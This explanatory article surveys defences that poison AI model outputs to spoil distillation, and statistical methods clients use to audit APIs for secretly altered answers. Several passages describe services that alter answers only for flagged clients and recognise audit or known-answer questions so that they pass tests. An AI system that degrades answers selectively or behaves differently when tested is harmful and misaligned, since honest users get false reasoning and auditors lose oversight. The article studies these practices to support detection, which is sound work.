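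After 100 training steps on school maths problems, one teacher, Qwen3-8B, gained 2.1 points on similar problems and 1.3 on harder ones. A second teacher gained slightly in maths and lost 2.4 points on a science test. Among students trained on the second teacher's output, a small Llama model lost between 9 and 21 points on four tests, and a small Gemma model lost between 20 and 39. The largest loss was on a test of common sense, although the defensive training had used only maths.

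The size of the harm is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues describe the student they compare against in two ways, once as a student trained on the ordinary teacher's answers and once as the small model before any distillation. Under the first description, part of the drop is improvement that the copier failed to get, while under the second, distillation left the small model worse than it was before.

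The method is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers made the second training aim about three times as strong as in their main tests, the teacher's and student's scores both fell to nearly zero. Even at the normal strength, they show a trace, which they call rare, that mixes languages and makes no sense but ends in the right answer. Their typical example is coherent but full of doubts and needless checks, which might make an honest reader distrust a correct answer.

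The defence is in the weights, so it affects every answer from the altered model. But Li and colleagues point out that a provider can store the altered layer separately and swap it in when it wants. A provider with a detector could use the ordinary layer for most customers and the altered one for suspects.

### Rewriting the trace

Ma and colleagues let the teacher answer normally and then had a second language model rewrite the reasoning before the client saw it. In the simplest version, they only tell the second model what the rewriting is for. In a stronger version, another model proposes instructions, the researchers train stand-in students on the text each instruction produces, and they use the scores to guide the next round of proposals. The rewritten text has to keep the correct answer and the general sense of the original.

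They report that this lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left the teacher's the same or better. The harm was greater for more capable students, perhaps because they learnt the faulty reasoning more thoroughly. If these results hold up, the method avoids the main drawback of antidistillation sampling, which, according to Ma and colleagues, often produces incoherent text when it is strong enough to work. Clients would also find the alteration much harder to spot, since the answer is right and the reasoning reads well. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) explicitly aims to make alteration hard to detect. Its method includes a penalty for the risk of detection and alters only a few influential parts of each trace.

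Ma and colleagues used the same rewriting to plant a watermark, an odd association that a student model learns in training and later shows in its answers to certain questions. The watermark gives the provider evidence of copying, and they designed it to leave both the teacher and the student as accurate as before.

All these results come from the methods' inventors, who chose the students and the tests. Less favourable results have since appeared in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose experiments include antidistillation sampling.

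### DistillGuard's test of nine defences

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler defences that a provider could apply to finished answers. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in maths, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang stored the answers, applied one defence at a time and trained a new student on each altered set with identical settings. Each student started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already capable open model. Differences between the students should therefore come from the defences or from chance.

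The nine defences were of three kinds:

- A second model paraphrased the answer, with low, medium or high freedom to restructure it.
- The teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of its answers with plausible wrong ones, which Jiang obtained by asking it to solve the problem but arrive at a wrong result.
- The service held something back, either by removing the reasoning or by cutting the answer off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

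The table gives the students' scores on 500 competition maths problems, 164 programming problems and a conversation test that another model marks out of ten. The last column gives the maths score the teacher would get when answering an honest user under the same defence, calculated from Jiang's figures for the proportional loss.

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher, maths |
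|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Paraphrase, low | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 78% |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | about 78% |
| Paraphrase, high | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 75.4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 68.4% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |
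| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 75.2% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly worked, and only in maths, where it more than halved the student's score. The student's programming score went up slightly. Jiang suggests that the defence fails for code because a program already contains the logic of its solution. The other differences in maths and code are small enough to be chance. On 500 maths problems, two equally good students could easily differ by five or six points, and the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% in programming is only four problems.

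False answers hurt the provider's own model, the teacher, far more than the student trained to copy it. When 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, the teacher's maths score fell by about 18 points and the student's by 1.2, so honest users would have borne nearly all the damage. The student got steadily worse at conversation, but lost only 0.57 points out of ten. Paraphrasing the answers lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12% and did not reliably protect against copying.

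### Why the measured protection is an upper bound

The copier in Jiang's tests asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. Real copiers may filter or verify the answers first, and they can fall back on the simpler method if that doesn't help. A defence that failed in the tests should therefore fail against real copiers too, and one that worked may give less protection in practice than Jiang measured.

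The bound applies only to this set-up. The teacher and student belonged to the same family of models, which may have made copying easier. Jiang says that a student from another family might be more vulnerable to the defences. The results table also leaves out the student's results before training, so it doesn't show how much the student gained from the unaltered answers. If the student gained little, the defences had little to prevent, and their failure would be less surprising.

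In the one successful case, the teacher's own score fell to 12.6%, even though deleting the working after the teacher has found the right answer shouldn't make that answer wrong. Jiang attributes the drop to the loss of the reasoning, but the filter may also have often removed or garbled the answer along with the working. In that case, the student did badly partly because it had trained on broken answers, and a more careful filter would hurt honest users less but might also protect less.

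Jiang concludes that a rewritten answer keeps its training value if it stays correct and keeps its meaning, which seems to contradict Ma and colleagues. The instructions may explain the difference. Jiang let the paraphraser reword answers but did not tell it to harm a student model, while Ma and colleagues asked for harm and, in the stronger version, selected the instructions that caused the most. Their rewriting may preserve the subject and result of the reasoning but remove the parts a student learns from. Jiang did not test antidistillation sampling, DOGe or the rewriting method, and settling the matter would require testing all of them on the same students.

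### Withholding the reasoning

Many providers already hide or shorten their models' reasoning, and Savani and colleagues name distillation as one incentive to do so. They present their method as a way to keep showing the reasoning, but the user then can't be sure it is what the model would normally have written.

A provider that withholds its model's reasoning removes information without falsifying any. A client who receives only the answer, or a text labelled as a summary, knows that something is missing and can allow for it. The withholding applies to everyone who uses the product, so testers can measure the loss and customers can compare providers. A client who receives a spoilt reasoning trace doesn't know that it has been altered and may build on faulty steps.

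Honest users still lose something when a service withholds the steps behind an answer. A student who wants to learn the method gets only the result, and an engineer can't find where a calculation went wrong. Older APIs caused a similar loss by withholding probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2022 that OpenAI's API returned only 2% of the available probabilities and AI21 Studio's only 0.03%. They argued that this hurt harmless users and made outside scrutiny harder.

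A poor summary of the reasoning can also mislead, and withholding the reasoning protects some skills from copying much better than others, as the programming scores in Jiang's test suggest. Even so, an honest client is better off knowing that reasoning has been left out than receiving false reasoning it can't detect.

### What providers are known to use

Google has come closest to saying that it uses such a defence, in its statement about real-time defences that degrade student models. "Real-time" suggests that Google acts while the suspicious traffic is still arriving, which would fit a selective defence. But Google does not name a method in the statement, and it could get the same effect by hiding more of Gemini's reasoning from suspected copiers.

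The other clue comes from leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which contains a setting called "fake_tools". A tool is a function that a model can call, for example to search files. If the setting's name is accurate, Anthropic could add descriptions of tools that don't exist, so that a student trained on recorded sessions would learn to call them. The setting's effect on Anthropic's servers is disputed and can't be determined from the leaked code, which runs on the user's computer. The setting is evidence that somebody at Anthropic worked on such a defence, but not that any customer has received a spoilt answer.

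Jiang writes that providers have deployed defences of this general type, including deliberate poisoning, but doesn't name a provider that poisons its answers. The published tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe and Jiang's nine defences used teacher models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. It is uncertain how well the methods would work on the much larger models that companies sell. A provider would also have to pay for extra computing on every answer it protected, which is one reason to protect only some.

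### Harm to honest clients

A provider that spoils everyone's answers needs no detector and can't miss a copier, but it also gives all its honest customers worse answers. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy by 10 points, and 1% of a million requests come from copiers. The other 990,000 requests, from honest customers, would receive about 99,000 additional wrong answers. With the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, the provider would alter only 9,900 honest requests and cause about 990 additional errors, a hundredth as many.

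The comparison makes the selective defence look better than it is, because a provider that alters few honest answers can alter them more severely and still cause few errors overall. If it raises the strength until accuracy on those answers falls by 50 points, it still adds only about 4,950 errors, but at least half of the altered answers are now wrong. A research group whose work always looks suspicious could receive such answers for months while the provider's average figures hardly changed.

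Some honest clients also train models. A hospital might have the provider's permission to train a small model that sorts letters, and a detector might still flag the hospital's many similar prompts. The staff could read a hundred of the answers and find no errors. The damage would appear only when the hospital's model made mistakes, and the staff would probably blame their training method or their choice of small model. If the service gave false final answers instead, the staff could at least find the errors by reading them.

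Benchmark testers, like people copying a model, send many similar problems in quick succession and often ask for full reasoning, so a detector might flag them too. The altered answers would then make the published score understate how well the model performs for most customers.

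## Statistical tests for altered answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so one odd answer is poor evidence that a service has altered anything. A client can get better evidence by comparing many answers with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the service claims to run. The client puts the same questions to both and tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. This works for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and many companies host for paying customers.

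A client who insisted on identical text would accuse honest services too, even with randomness switched off. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the most probable token, so the same model should write the same text every time. But when Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this on 100 prompts with two open models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the services' texts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. They attribute this to small differences in how graphics chips calculate and in the software each service runs. Once a rounding error changes one token, the rest of the text can diverge.

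### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two sets of answers as wholes. Their main test works as follows:

1. The client chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia, each 100 characters long and in one of five languages, and asked the model to continue the paragraph.
2. It collects an average of ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from the reference model, with the same settings. That makes 250 answers from each, of up to 50 tokens.
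3. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is the similarity, k.
4. It averages k over pairs of service answers (s, s′), pairs of reference answers (r, r′) and mixed pairs (s, r), and computes

D² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(r, r′) − 2 × mean k(s, r)

5. It works out how large D² could get by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, deal them at random into two groups, recompute D² and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a D² at least as large as the real one. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, often 0.05, the client concludes that the two sources differ.

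D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the sources are the same, mixed pairs are as alike as pairs from the same source, and D² is close to zero. In the earlier example, the model answered "Canberra" with probability 0.97 and "Sydney" with 0.02, and someone changed these to 0.80 and 0.19. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, and all other answers count as a single answer, then D² = 0.676 + 0.941 − 2 × 0.780 = 0.058. This equals the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, 0.17² + 0.17².

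A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% on models that they had compressed or watermarked themselves. Compression here means quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. The test was much weaker against the mildest form, 16-bit weights. It could also detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. When the researchers swapped in a different model, the test nearly always detected the change, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

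That spillover from code to Wikipedia would not help detect a service that alters answers selectively. If a provider switches on a small add-on only for flagged requests, all other requests, including Wikipedia prompts, would reach the ordinary model, and the test would detect no change.

### Results at commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models at nine companies. They used the stricter limit of 0.01, repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats found a difference. They accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. If all 31 had been genuine, about 0.3 would have failed on average at this limit, so chance can't explain the result.

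Some of the differences were large. The researchers estimated that Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also varied too little. In one example, its three continuations of a book citation all named the same publisher and year, while the reference model's varied. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect their answers. One was Together, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

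*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer and smaller check of four commercial endpoints. Llama 3.2 3B at both Nebius and Novita differed from the researchers' own copy in at least 94% of repeated tests, whether they used MMD or their own method. Gemma at Nebius did not differ clearly. A Mistral model at Hugging Face failed every MMD test because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. The failure rate dropped to 21% after the researchers restored the space.

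These figures cover a few open models and are one to two years old. They show that undisclosed differences were common, but not that any service treated one customer worse than another.

### What it costs to detect partial alteration

The failures above concern endpoints that probably served every request in the same way. A service that alters only some answers is much harder to catch. Suppose a share q of the answers comes from an altered model A and the rest from the genuine model P. For any feature of the answers that the client averages, the average the client sees is

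(1 − q) × (average under P) + q × (average under A)

Subtracting this from the average under P leaves q × (average under P − average under A). Every difference between the two sources therefore shrinks by the factor q, and so does the distance D. (Gao and colleagues use the name MMD for D², which shrinks by q². Others, including *AgentProv* (2026), use it for D itself.)

The random error in an average of n answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To stand out from the error, the difference has to satisfy

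qD > c/√n, which means n > c² / (q²D²)

where c depends on how certain the client wants to be. The number of answers needed therefore grows as 1/q². Zhu and colleagues prove a matching result for their own test, in which the sample size is inversely proportional to a squared distance.

The table assumes that 250 answers are enough when the service alters every answer. The cost is scaled up from $0.14, the price of a Wikipedia audit at the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues tested. The last column repeats the earlier simple model's calculation, in which the client recognises each altered answer on sight and wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

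| Share altered (q) | Answers needed for the statistical test | Approximate cost | Checks needed if each altered answer is recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | $0.14 | 1 |
| 50% | 1,000 | $0.56 | 5 |
| 20% | 6,250 | $3.50 | 14 |
| 10% | 25,000 | $14 | 29 |
| 1% | 2,500,000 | $1,400 | 299 |

The gap between the two methods is large because no single answer in the statistical test proves anything. A client who can mix in questions with known answers should do so, though this fails when altered answers are only slightly worse. The number of requests is often a bigger obstacle than their cost, since sending 2.5 million could itself trigger a detector.

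Experiments confirm that the power drops quickly. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed Llama model with 70 billion weights into those of the original. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate as when every answer came from the original. They also found power below 20% on smaller models even when every answer came from the compressed version, which is far worse than Gao and colleagues reported. It isn't clear why the two papers disagree. To find out how well the test works for its own purposes, a client can compress its reference model and measure how often the test detects the change.

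The calculation treats the altered answers as a random sample of all answers, but a detector picks them by subject, account or behaviour. This can make alteration easier for the client to detect. If a service alters every answer about chip design, and such questions make up 1% of the client's traffic, testing 250 answers about chip design gives the same chance of detecting the alteration as testing 2.5 million general ones. But the client has to guess the right subject and correct for the number of guesses. If it tests 20 subjects at the 0.05 limit without this correction, it should expect one false alarm.

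*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method for auditing resellers that gives a yes-or-no verdict and estimates the share of requests that went to another model. The share is more useful than the verdict to a client that may be getting altered answers only some of the time.

### Services that recognise the test

Every calculation so far assumes that the service treats test questions like any others. Zhu and colleagues write the share as q(x), a function of the prompt x, and let it also depend on the client's earlier requests. If q(x) is zero for every test prompt, no number of samples will reveal the alteration.

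A service can sometimes recognise a test easily. Cai and colleagues describe one that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sends the matches to the genuine model and sends the rest to a cheaper one. A service could also look for repetition, since ordinary customers rarely ask for ten continuations of the same Wikipedia snippet. It doesn't need to be certain that a client is an auditor, because it can lower q whenever it suspects one. Volkswagen's software similarly reduced a car's emissions when it detected an emissions test.

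Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues gave three models other than LLaMA the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and most of their answers gave that identity. Models also misidentify themselves without such an instruction. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 that identified themselves as something else, often ChatGPT, usually because their developers had trained them on another model's output.

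LLMmap identifies models by how they respond to eight unusual prompts, such as a harmful request, a sentence in mixed languages or the question "Who created you?". A trained classifier picks the most likely of 42 models and is right about 95% of the time. Three prompts are enough for 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for a Llama model that LLMmap confused with fine-tuned versions of the same model. If a provider secretly added a small fine-tuned component to a model, the altered model might therefore still pass as the original.

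The paper treats anyone who identifies the model as an attacker, since someone who knows the model can choose attacks that work on it. It tests a defence that scans each answer for the name of a model or company, or for stock refusal phrases. If the defence finds one, it returns either a fixed "I cannot answer that" or an answer from a randomly chosen model. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than 50%, and the random model worked better because it misled the classifier. The random-model version is selective output poisoning aimed at a client trying to identify the model.

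The defence has two weaknesses. Ordinary customers also get refusals and ask who made the model, so they would receive strange answers too. The person asking can also change the questions. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the two kinds of prompt that the defence looks for and achieved comparable accuracy. They also tried 30 random everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or summarising a paragraph. These reached high accuracy after more attempts, and a service can't refuse or alter such requests without becoming useless.

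### A test that uses ordinary questions

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test around this problem. It sends each prompt to the service only once and takes the prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT:

1. The client sends 100 prompts to the service and gets one answer to each. It runs every prompt 100 times on the reference model.
2. It scores each answer by how surprising the reference model finds it. At every position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually contains.
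3. For each prompt, it works out what fraction r of the reference answers score lower than the service's answer, and breaks ties at random.
4. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers, so the 100 values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The client measures the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

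Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, the evenly spread values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² of about 0.02. The values 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, above the limit of roughly 0.45 for a 5% false-alarm rate. In this second example, the service's answers are consistently more surprising than they should be.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all values of q from 0 to 1. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model, the average was 39%, compared with 21% for MMD with the same number of requests. For Llama the two were nearly equal, at 64% and 63%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. Both were much better at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore the model's safety rules, averaging 86% to 90% for the new test and 75% to 82% for MMD. This is the closest published result to the hidden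 prompt changes that Anthropic listed for Claude Fable 5, but an instruction to ignore safety rules changes a model's behaviour drastically. A subtler instruction, such as one to keep to textbook generalities, would probably be harder to detect.

The new test uses inconspicuous questions, but it does not hide the client that sends them. If the service has flagged an account, a test from a new account measures how the service treats the new account, not the flagged one. Zhu and colleagues also have not tried the test against a service whose operators know how the test works. Those operators could have the genuine model answer any prompt on which the cheap model was likely to get an unusual score.

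The test also needs the reference model's token probabilities, which rules out closed models like Claude and GPT. For these, a client can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This reveals a change, but it can't detect alteration that was present from the start, because the reference answers would be altered too.

### Token probabilities and nearly tied words

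If an API returns token probabilities along with the text, a client can notice small changes from far fewer answers. In the Canberra example, a client that sees the probability can notice the fall from 0.97 to 0.80 in one answer, while a client that sees only text would need about 20 to have a good chance of noticing it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a monitoring method. The client regularly sends the same request, asks for a single token and compares the average log probabilities with earlier ones. It uses averages because log probabilities usually vary slightly even when nothing has changed. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. But the service decides whether to provide log probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, four of the 11 services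 they compared, including Anthropic, provided none. They add that a dishonest service could reserve genuine probabilities for requests it recognises as audits.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method that works with text alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's first choice. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model can make one of these tokens much more likely than the other. If the change raises one token's score by 0.2, the odds move from 50:50 to about 55:45 at a temperature of 1, which is hard to detect, but to about 88:12 at a temperature of 0.1. The method costs a thirtieth as much as existing ones, and border inputs were easy to find for most of the endpoints tested.

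In the formula above, border inputs make D larger, so n can be smaller, but they don't change q(x). A client that sends the same odd prompt every day for one token of output may well be easier to recognise than one that asks ordinary questions. If the service recognises the client, it can keep answering that prompt with the original model.

For agents, a test can compare tool choices instead of text. *AgentProv* gives the model standard situations, records which of the available tools it picks, and computes the MMD between those choices and the reference model's. Because there are so few possible answers, the test can detect any difference in how often the model picks each tool, given enough samples. A wrong choice of tool is also the kind of alteration that could most harm an agent's user.

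### Comparing two channels

Regulators who audit algorithms face a similar problem. European law can require a platform to open a special API for auditors, and the platform then knows that everyone who uses it is an auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who sees only this API can't detect manipulated answers if they meet the legal standard. The platform can connect the API to a second model that meets the standard, and the auditor then learns only about that model, however many questions they ask.

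An auditor can test for altered answers by comparing the API with a channel that the platform has not prepared for auditors, such as the interface its users see. The two rarely match perfectly, even when the platform is honest. An audit API might have a field for an applicant's sex while the public form has only a name, so the auditor has to guess the sex from the name and will sometimes be wrong. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches an honest platform would produce and flags the platform only if there are clearly more.

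In one simulation, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes gave women a positive result at 24% of the rate for men, well below the 80% the auditor required. The platform passed the audit when it changed 32% of the women's negative results to positive on the audit API. The auditor guessed sex from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. When it compared the answers to 127 of its 750 queries with those from the public interface, it had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation. With about 340 comparisons, detection was practically certain.

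The estimate of honest mismatches has to come from an independent source, because the platform could supply a figure high enough to cover its manipulation. The method also assumes that the platform doesn't recognise the auditor on the public channel. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest changing network addresses and imitating human behaviour, but the detectors described earlier are built to detect these tactics. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls the design of audits that withstand advanced manipulation an open problem.

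A customer of a language model could compare the API's answers with those of the company's chat app in the same way. A mismatch alone would be weak evidence of alteration, because chat apps usually add their own instructions. The customer would have to find out how much those instructions change the answers before attributing the remaining difference to alteration by the service.

### Innocent differences, and the question of intent

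A low p-value indicates that two sets of answers are unlikely to come from the same source, but not why they differ, and there are many ordinary reasons. The missing space at Hugging Face alone made the model fail every MMD test. A service may also run different software from the client, use another default temperature, store answers to similar questions or update the model. Cai and colleagues found that differences in software alone could produce a large MMD between two copies of the same model, even at a provider with a good reputation.

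A client who tests an unchanged service every day at the 0.05 significance level will also get about 18 false alarms a year by chance. Before accusing anyone, the client should repeat the test with new prompts, check the settings and look for trivial formatting differences in the raw text.

Compression is harder to excuse, because the customer may be paying for the full model, though its effect on quality can be slight. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, an 8-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 77.8% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 78.2% for the original, and did better than the original on a set of difficult science questions. A statistical test might therefore detect a change that makes no practical difference to the customer. A service could also give a wrong answer to one important question a month and still pass every test. As *DiFR* (2025) points out,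 both MMD and the rank-based test check whether the answers as a whole fit the reference model, so neither can verify individual answers.

These methods cannot establish intent, however much they are refined. A service that compresses its model to save money could return the same answers, with the same probabilities, as one that weakens its model to harm a competitor. The tests use only the answers, so they would give the same result for both. Evidence of intent has to come from internal documents, source code or an admission. Anthropic's hidden limits were known to be deliberate because the company said so in its system card. A client who had only measured weaker answers could not have ruled out a bug.

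The tests also don't show whether a service alters answers only for the clients it flags. A client that finds its answers worse than the reference model's can't tell whether other customers' answers are worse too. To find out, the client would need answers that the same service gave at about the same time to a customer it had not flagged.

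## Cross-checks, known-answer questions and indistinguishable requests

Statistical tests assess a service's answers in bulk, but a client often has to decide whether to act on a single answer. Checking that answer directly is safest, because the check works regardless of who produced the answer or whether the service has flagged the client. Where this is impossible or impractical, the client has to rely on assumptions about other services or about what this service can recognise.

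### Checking the answer itself

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A client that asks for the factors of 8,051 and receives 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Similarly, proof checkers such as Lean accept only the steps in a formal proof that their rules allow, so barring a bug in the checker, a service can't get an invalid proof accepted. The client still has to make sure that the proof is of the right statement. A service might return a valid proof that a sorting program always puts its output in order, without proving that the output contains the same items as the input. The proven statement would also be true of a program that always returned an empty list.

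The practical way to check most code is to run it on inputs whose correct results the client knows. If faulty code fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault and 300 have a 5% chance. A malicious service could put the fault where tests rarely reach, such as in the handling of 29 February. The tests should also come from a different source than the code, because an agent that asks one service for both may receive faulty code and tests that miss the fault.

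Facts are generally harder to check, but an agent that finds a cheap fare can check the price by going as far as the payment page. Properly checking a summary of a 300-page contract, however, requires reading the contract.

### Asking other services

A client that can't check an answer can put the question to several services and take the majority's answer. Suppose three services are each wrong 8% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is

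3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.018

The majority is therefore wrong at most about 1.8% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because two services can give different wrong answers, which leaves no majority and lets the client see that something is wrong. A more cautious client could act only when all three agree. It would accept a wrong answer at most 0.05% of the time, but would have to check about 22% of the questions in some other way.

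Real models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

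A larger panel doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the majority didn't always choose that answer. Weak models may explain part of the gap, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

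These studies show that agreement is weaker evidence of truth than the 1.8% suggests. They measured unintentional errors, so they don't show how well a vote works when one of the services alters its answers on purpose. In principle, deliberate alteration is easier to handle when only one service does it, because the others would outvote or at least contradict it.

However, several services may pass on the same alteration. Three assistants that consult the same search engine can all repeat one false results page. If three resellers buy from the same model provider, the client may receive the same altered answer three times. Websites may also buy bot detection from the same vendor, whose detector can then flag a client on all of them.

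When websites share a detector, voting across them can be useless to the clients who need it most. Suppose the detector flags 10% of clients, and each of three websites independently falsifies 80% of its answers to flagged clients and none of its answers to others. Each site is wrong 8% of the time across all clients, as before. But for about 90% of a flagged client's questions, at least two of the three sites will give false answers. If those false answers match, the majority vote will be wrong slightly more often than a single site, which is wrong 80% of the time for that client.

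### Asking again through an ordinary session

A client can also compare its answer with the one an ordinary customer of the same service gets, for example by having an employee open the same page in a browser. The rank trackers use a similar check when they repeat a suspicious search in a new session. Both answers should come from the same model or database, so this comparison avoids many of the differences between rival services. It works only if the service doesn't flag the second session or link it to the first.

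A mismatch can still have an innocent cause, so the client should use questions with one right answer, send the requests being compared at nearly the same time and repeat the comparison. It also needs a third source to find out which answer is correct.

### Known-answer questions

A client can estimate how often a service is wrong by mixing known-answer questions into its real traffic. Suppose an honest service gets 90% of such questions right. If it then makes 8% of its answers wrong, its accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8%. The number of questions needed to notice a fall from p₀ to p₁ is about

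n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall in accuracy from 90% to 82.8%, n is about 127 questions. An unaltered service would get about 114 of those right and an altered one about 105, so the client raises the alarm at 108 or fewer.

The table shows the effect of altering fewer answers. The last column assumes that one request in 20 is a known-answer question. It gives the number of real answers the service has altered by the time the client has asked enough of these questions.

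| Answers made wrong | Accuracy | Known-answer questions needed | Real answers spoilt by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 82.8% | about 127 | about 170 |
| 4% | 86.4% | about 470 | about 320 |
| 2% | 88.2% | about 1,800 | about 620 |
| 0.8% | 89.3% | about 11,000 | about 1,500 |

A service that alters a tenth as many answers can thus spoil almost nine times as many before the client is likely to notice.

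The calculation assumes that the client knows the honest accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate that figure from an earlier period when it trusted the service, it needs about 280 questions from each period instead of 127 in all. With easier questions that an honest service gets right 99% of the time, the client needs only about 33 to detect an 8% alteration, and can raise the alarm at the second mistake. But easy questions reveal little about a service that alters only its answers to hard ones.

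All these figures hold only if the service treats known-answer questions like the rest. If it recognises them and does not alter its answers to them, its score stays at 90% no matter how many the client asks.

The best evidence on whether a service could recognise known-answer questions comes from crowdsourcing. Companies pay people online to label pictures or text, and mix in known-answer "gold" questions to catch careless workers. Ideally, gold questions have clear answers, look like the real ones and rarely repeat, but experts have to write them, so companies keep the set small and reuse it. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that exploits this repetition. Each cooperating worker's browser sends a fingerprint of every question to a shared server, which counts how often each one appears. If 100 workers each answer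 20 real questions that nobody else sees and five from a pool of 25 gold ones, each real question appears once and each gold question about 20 times.

The system could pick out likely gold questions in real data from a commercial platform, and it withstood various attempts to randomise or automatically generate them. Workers who used it spent more time on the questions it marked but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. A service that wanted to deceive its client could use the same information to answer the likely gold questions correctly and alter its other answers. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a defence that reportedly kept the combined labels accurate even when fake accounts tried to game the gold questions, though this defence was also designed for human workers.

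A model provider could count repeats without anyone's cooperation, because it sees every client's requests. Cai and colleagues didn't measure how well a provider could recognise benchmark questions, and no known published study has tested known-answer questions against a provider that adapts to them.

A client can avoid the problem by waiting until the real answers have arrived before choosing which ones to check. A publisher with 10,000 machine translations could draw 127 at random and pay a translator to examine them. The service can't have given those 127 special treatment, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. The sample size is the same as before, but each check costs more, and the method works only where somebody can establish the right answer.

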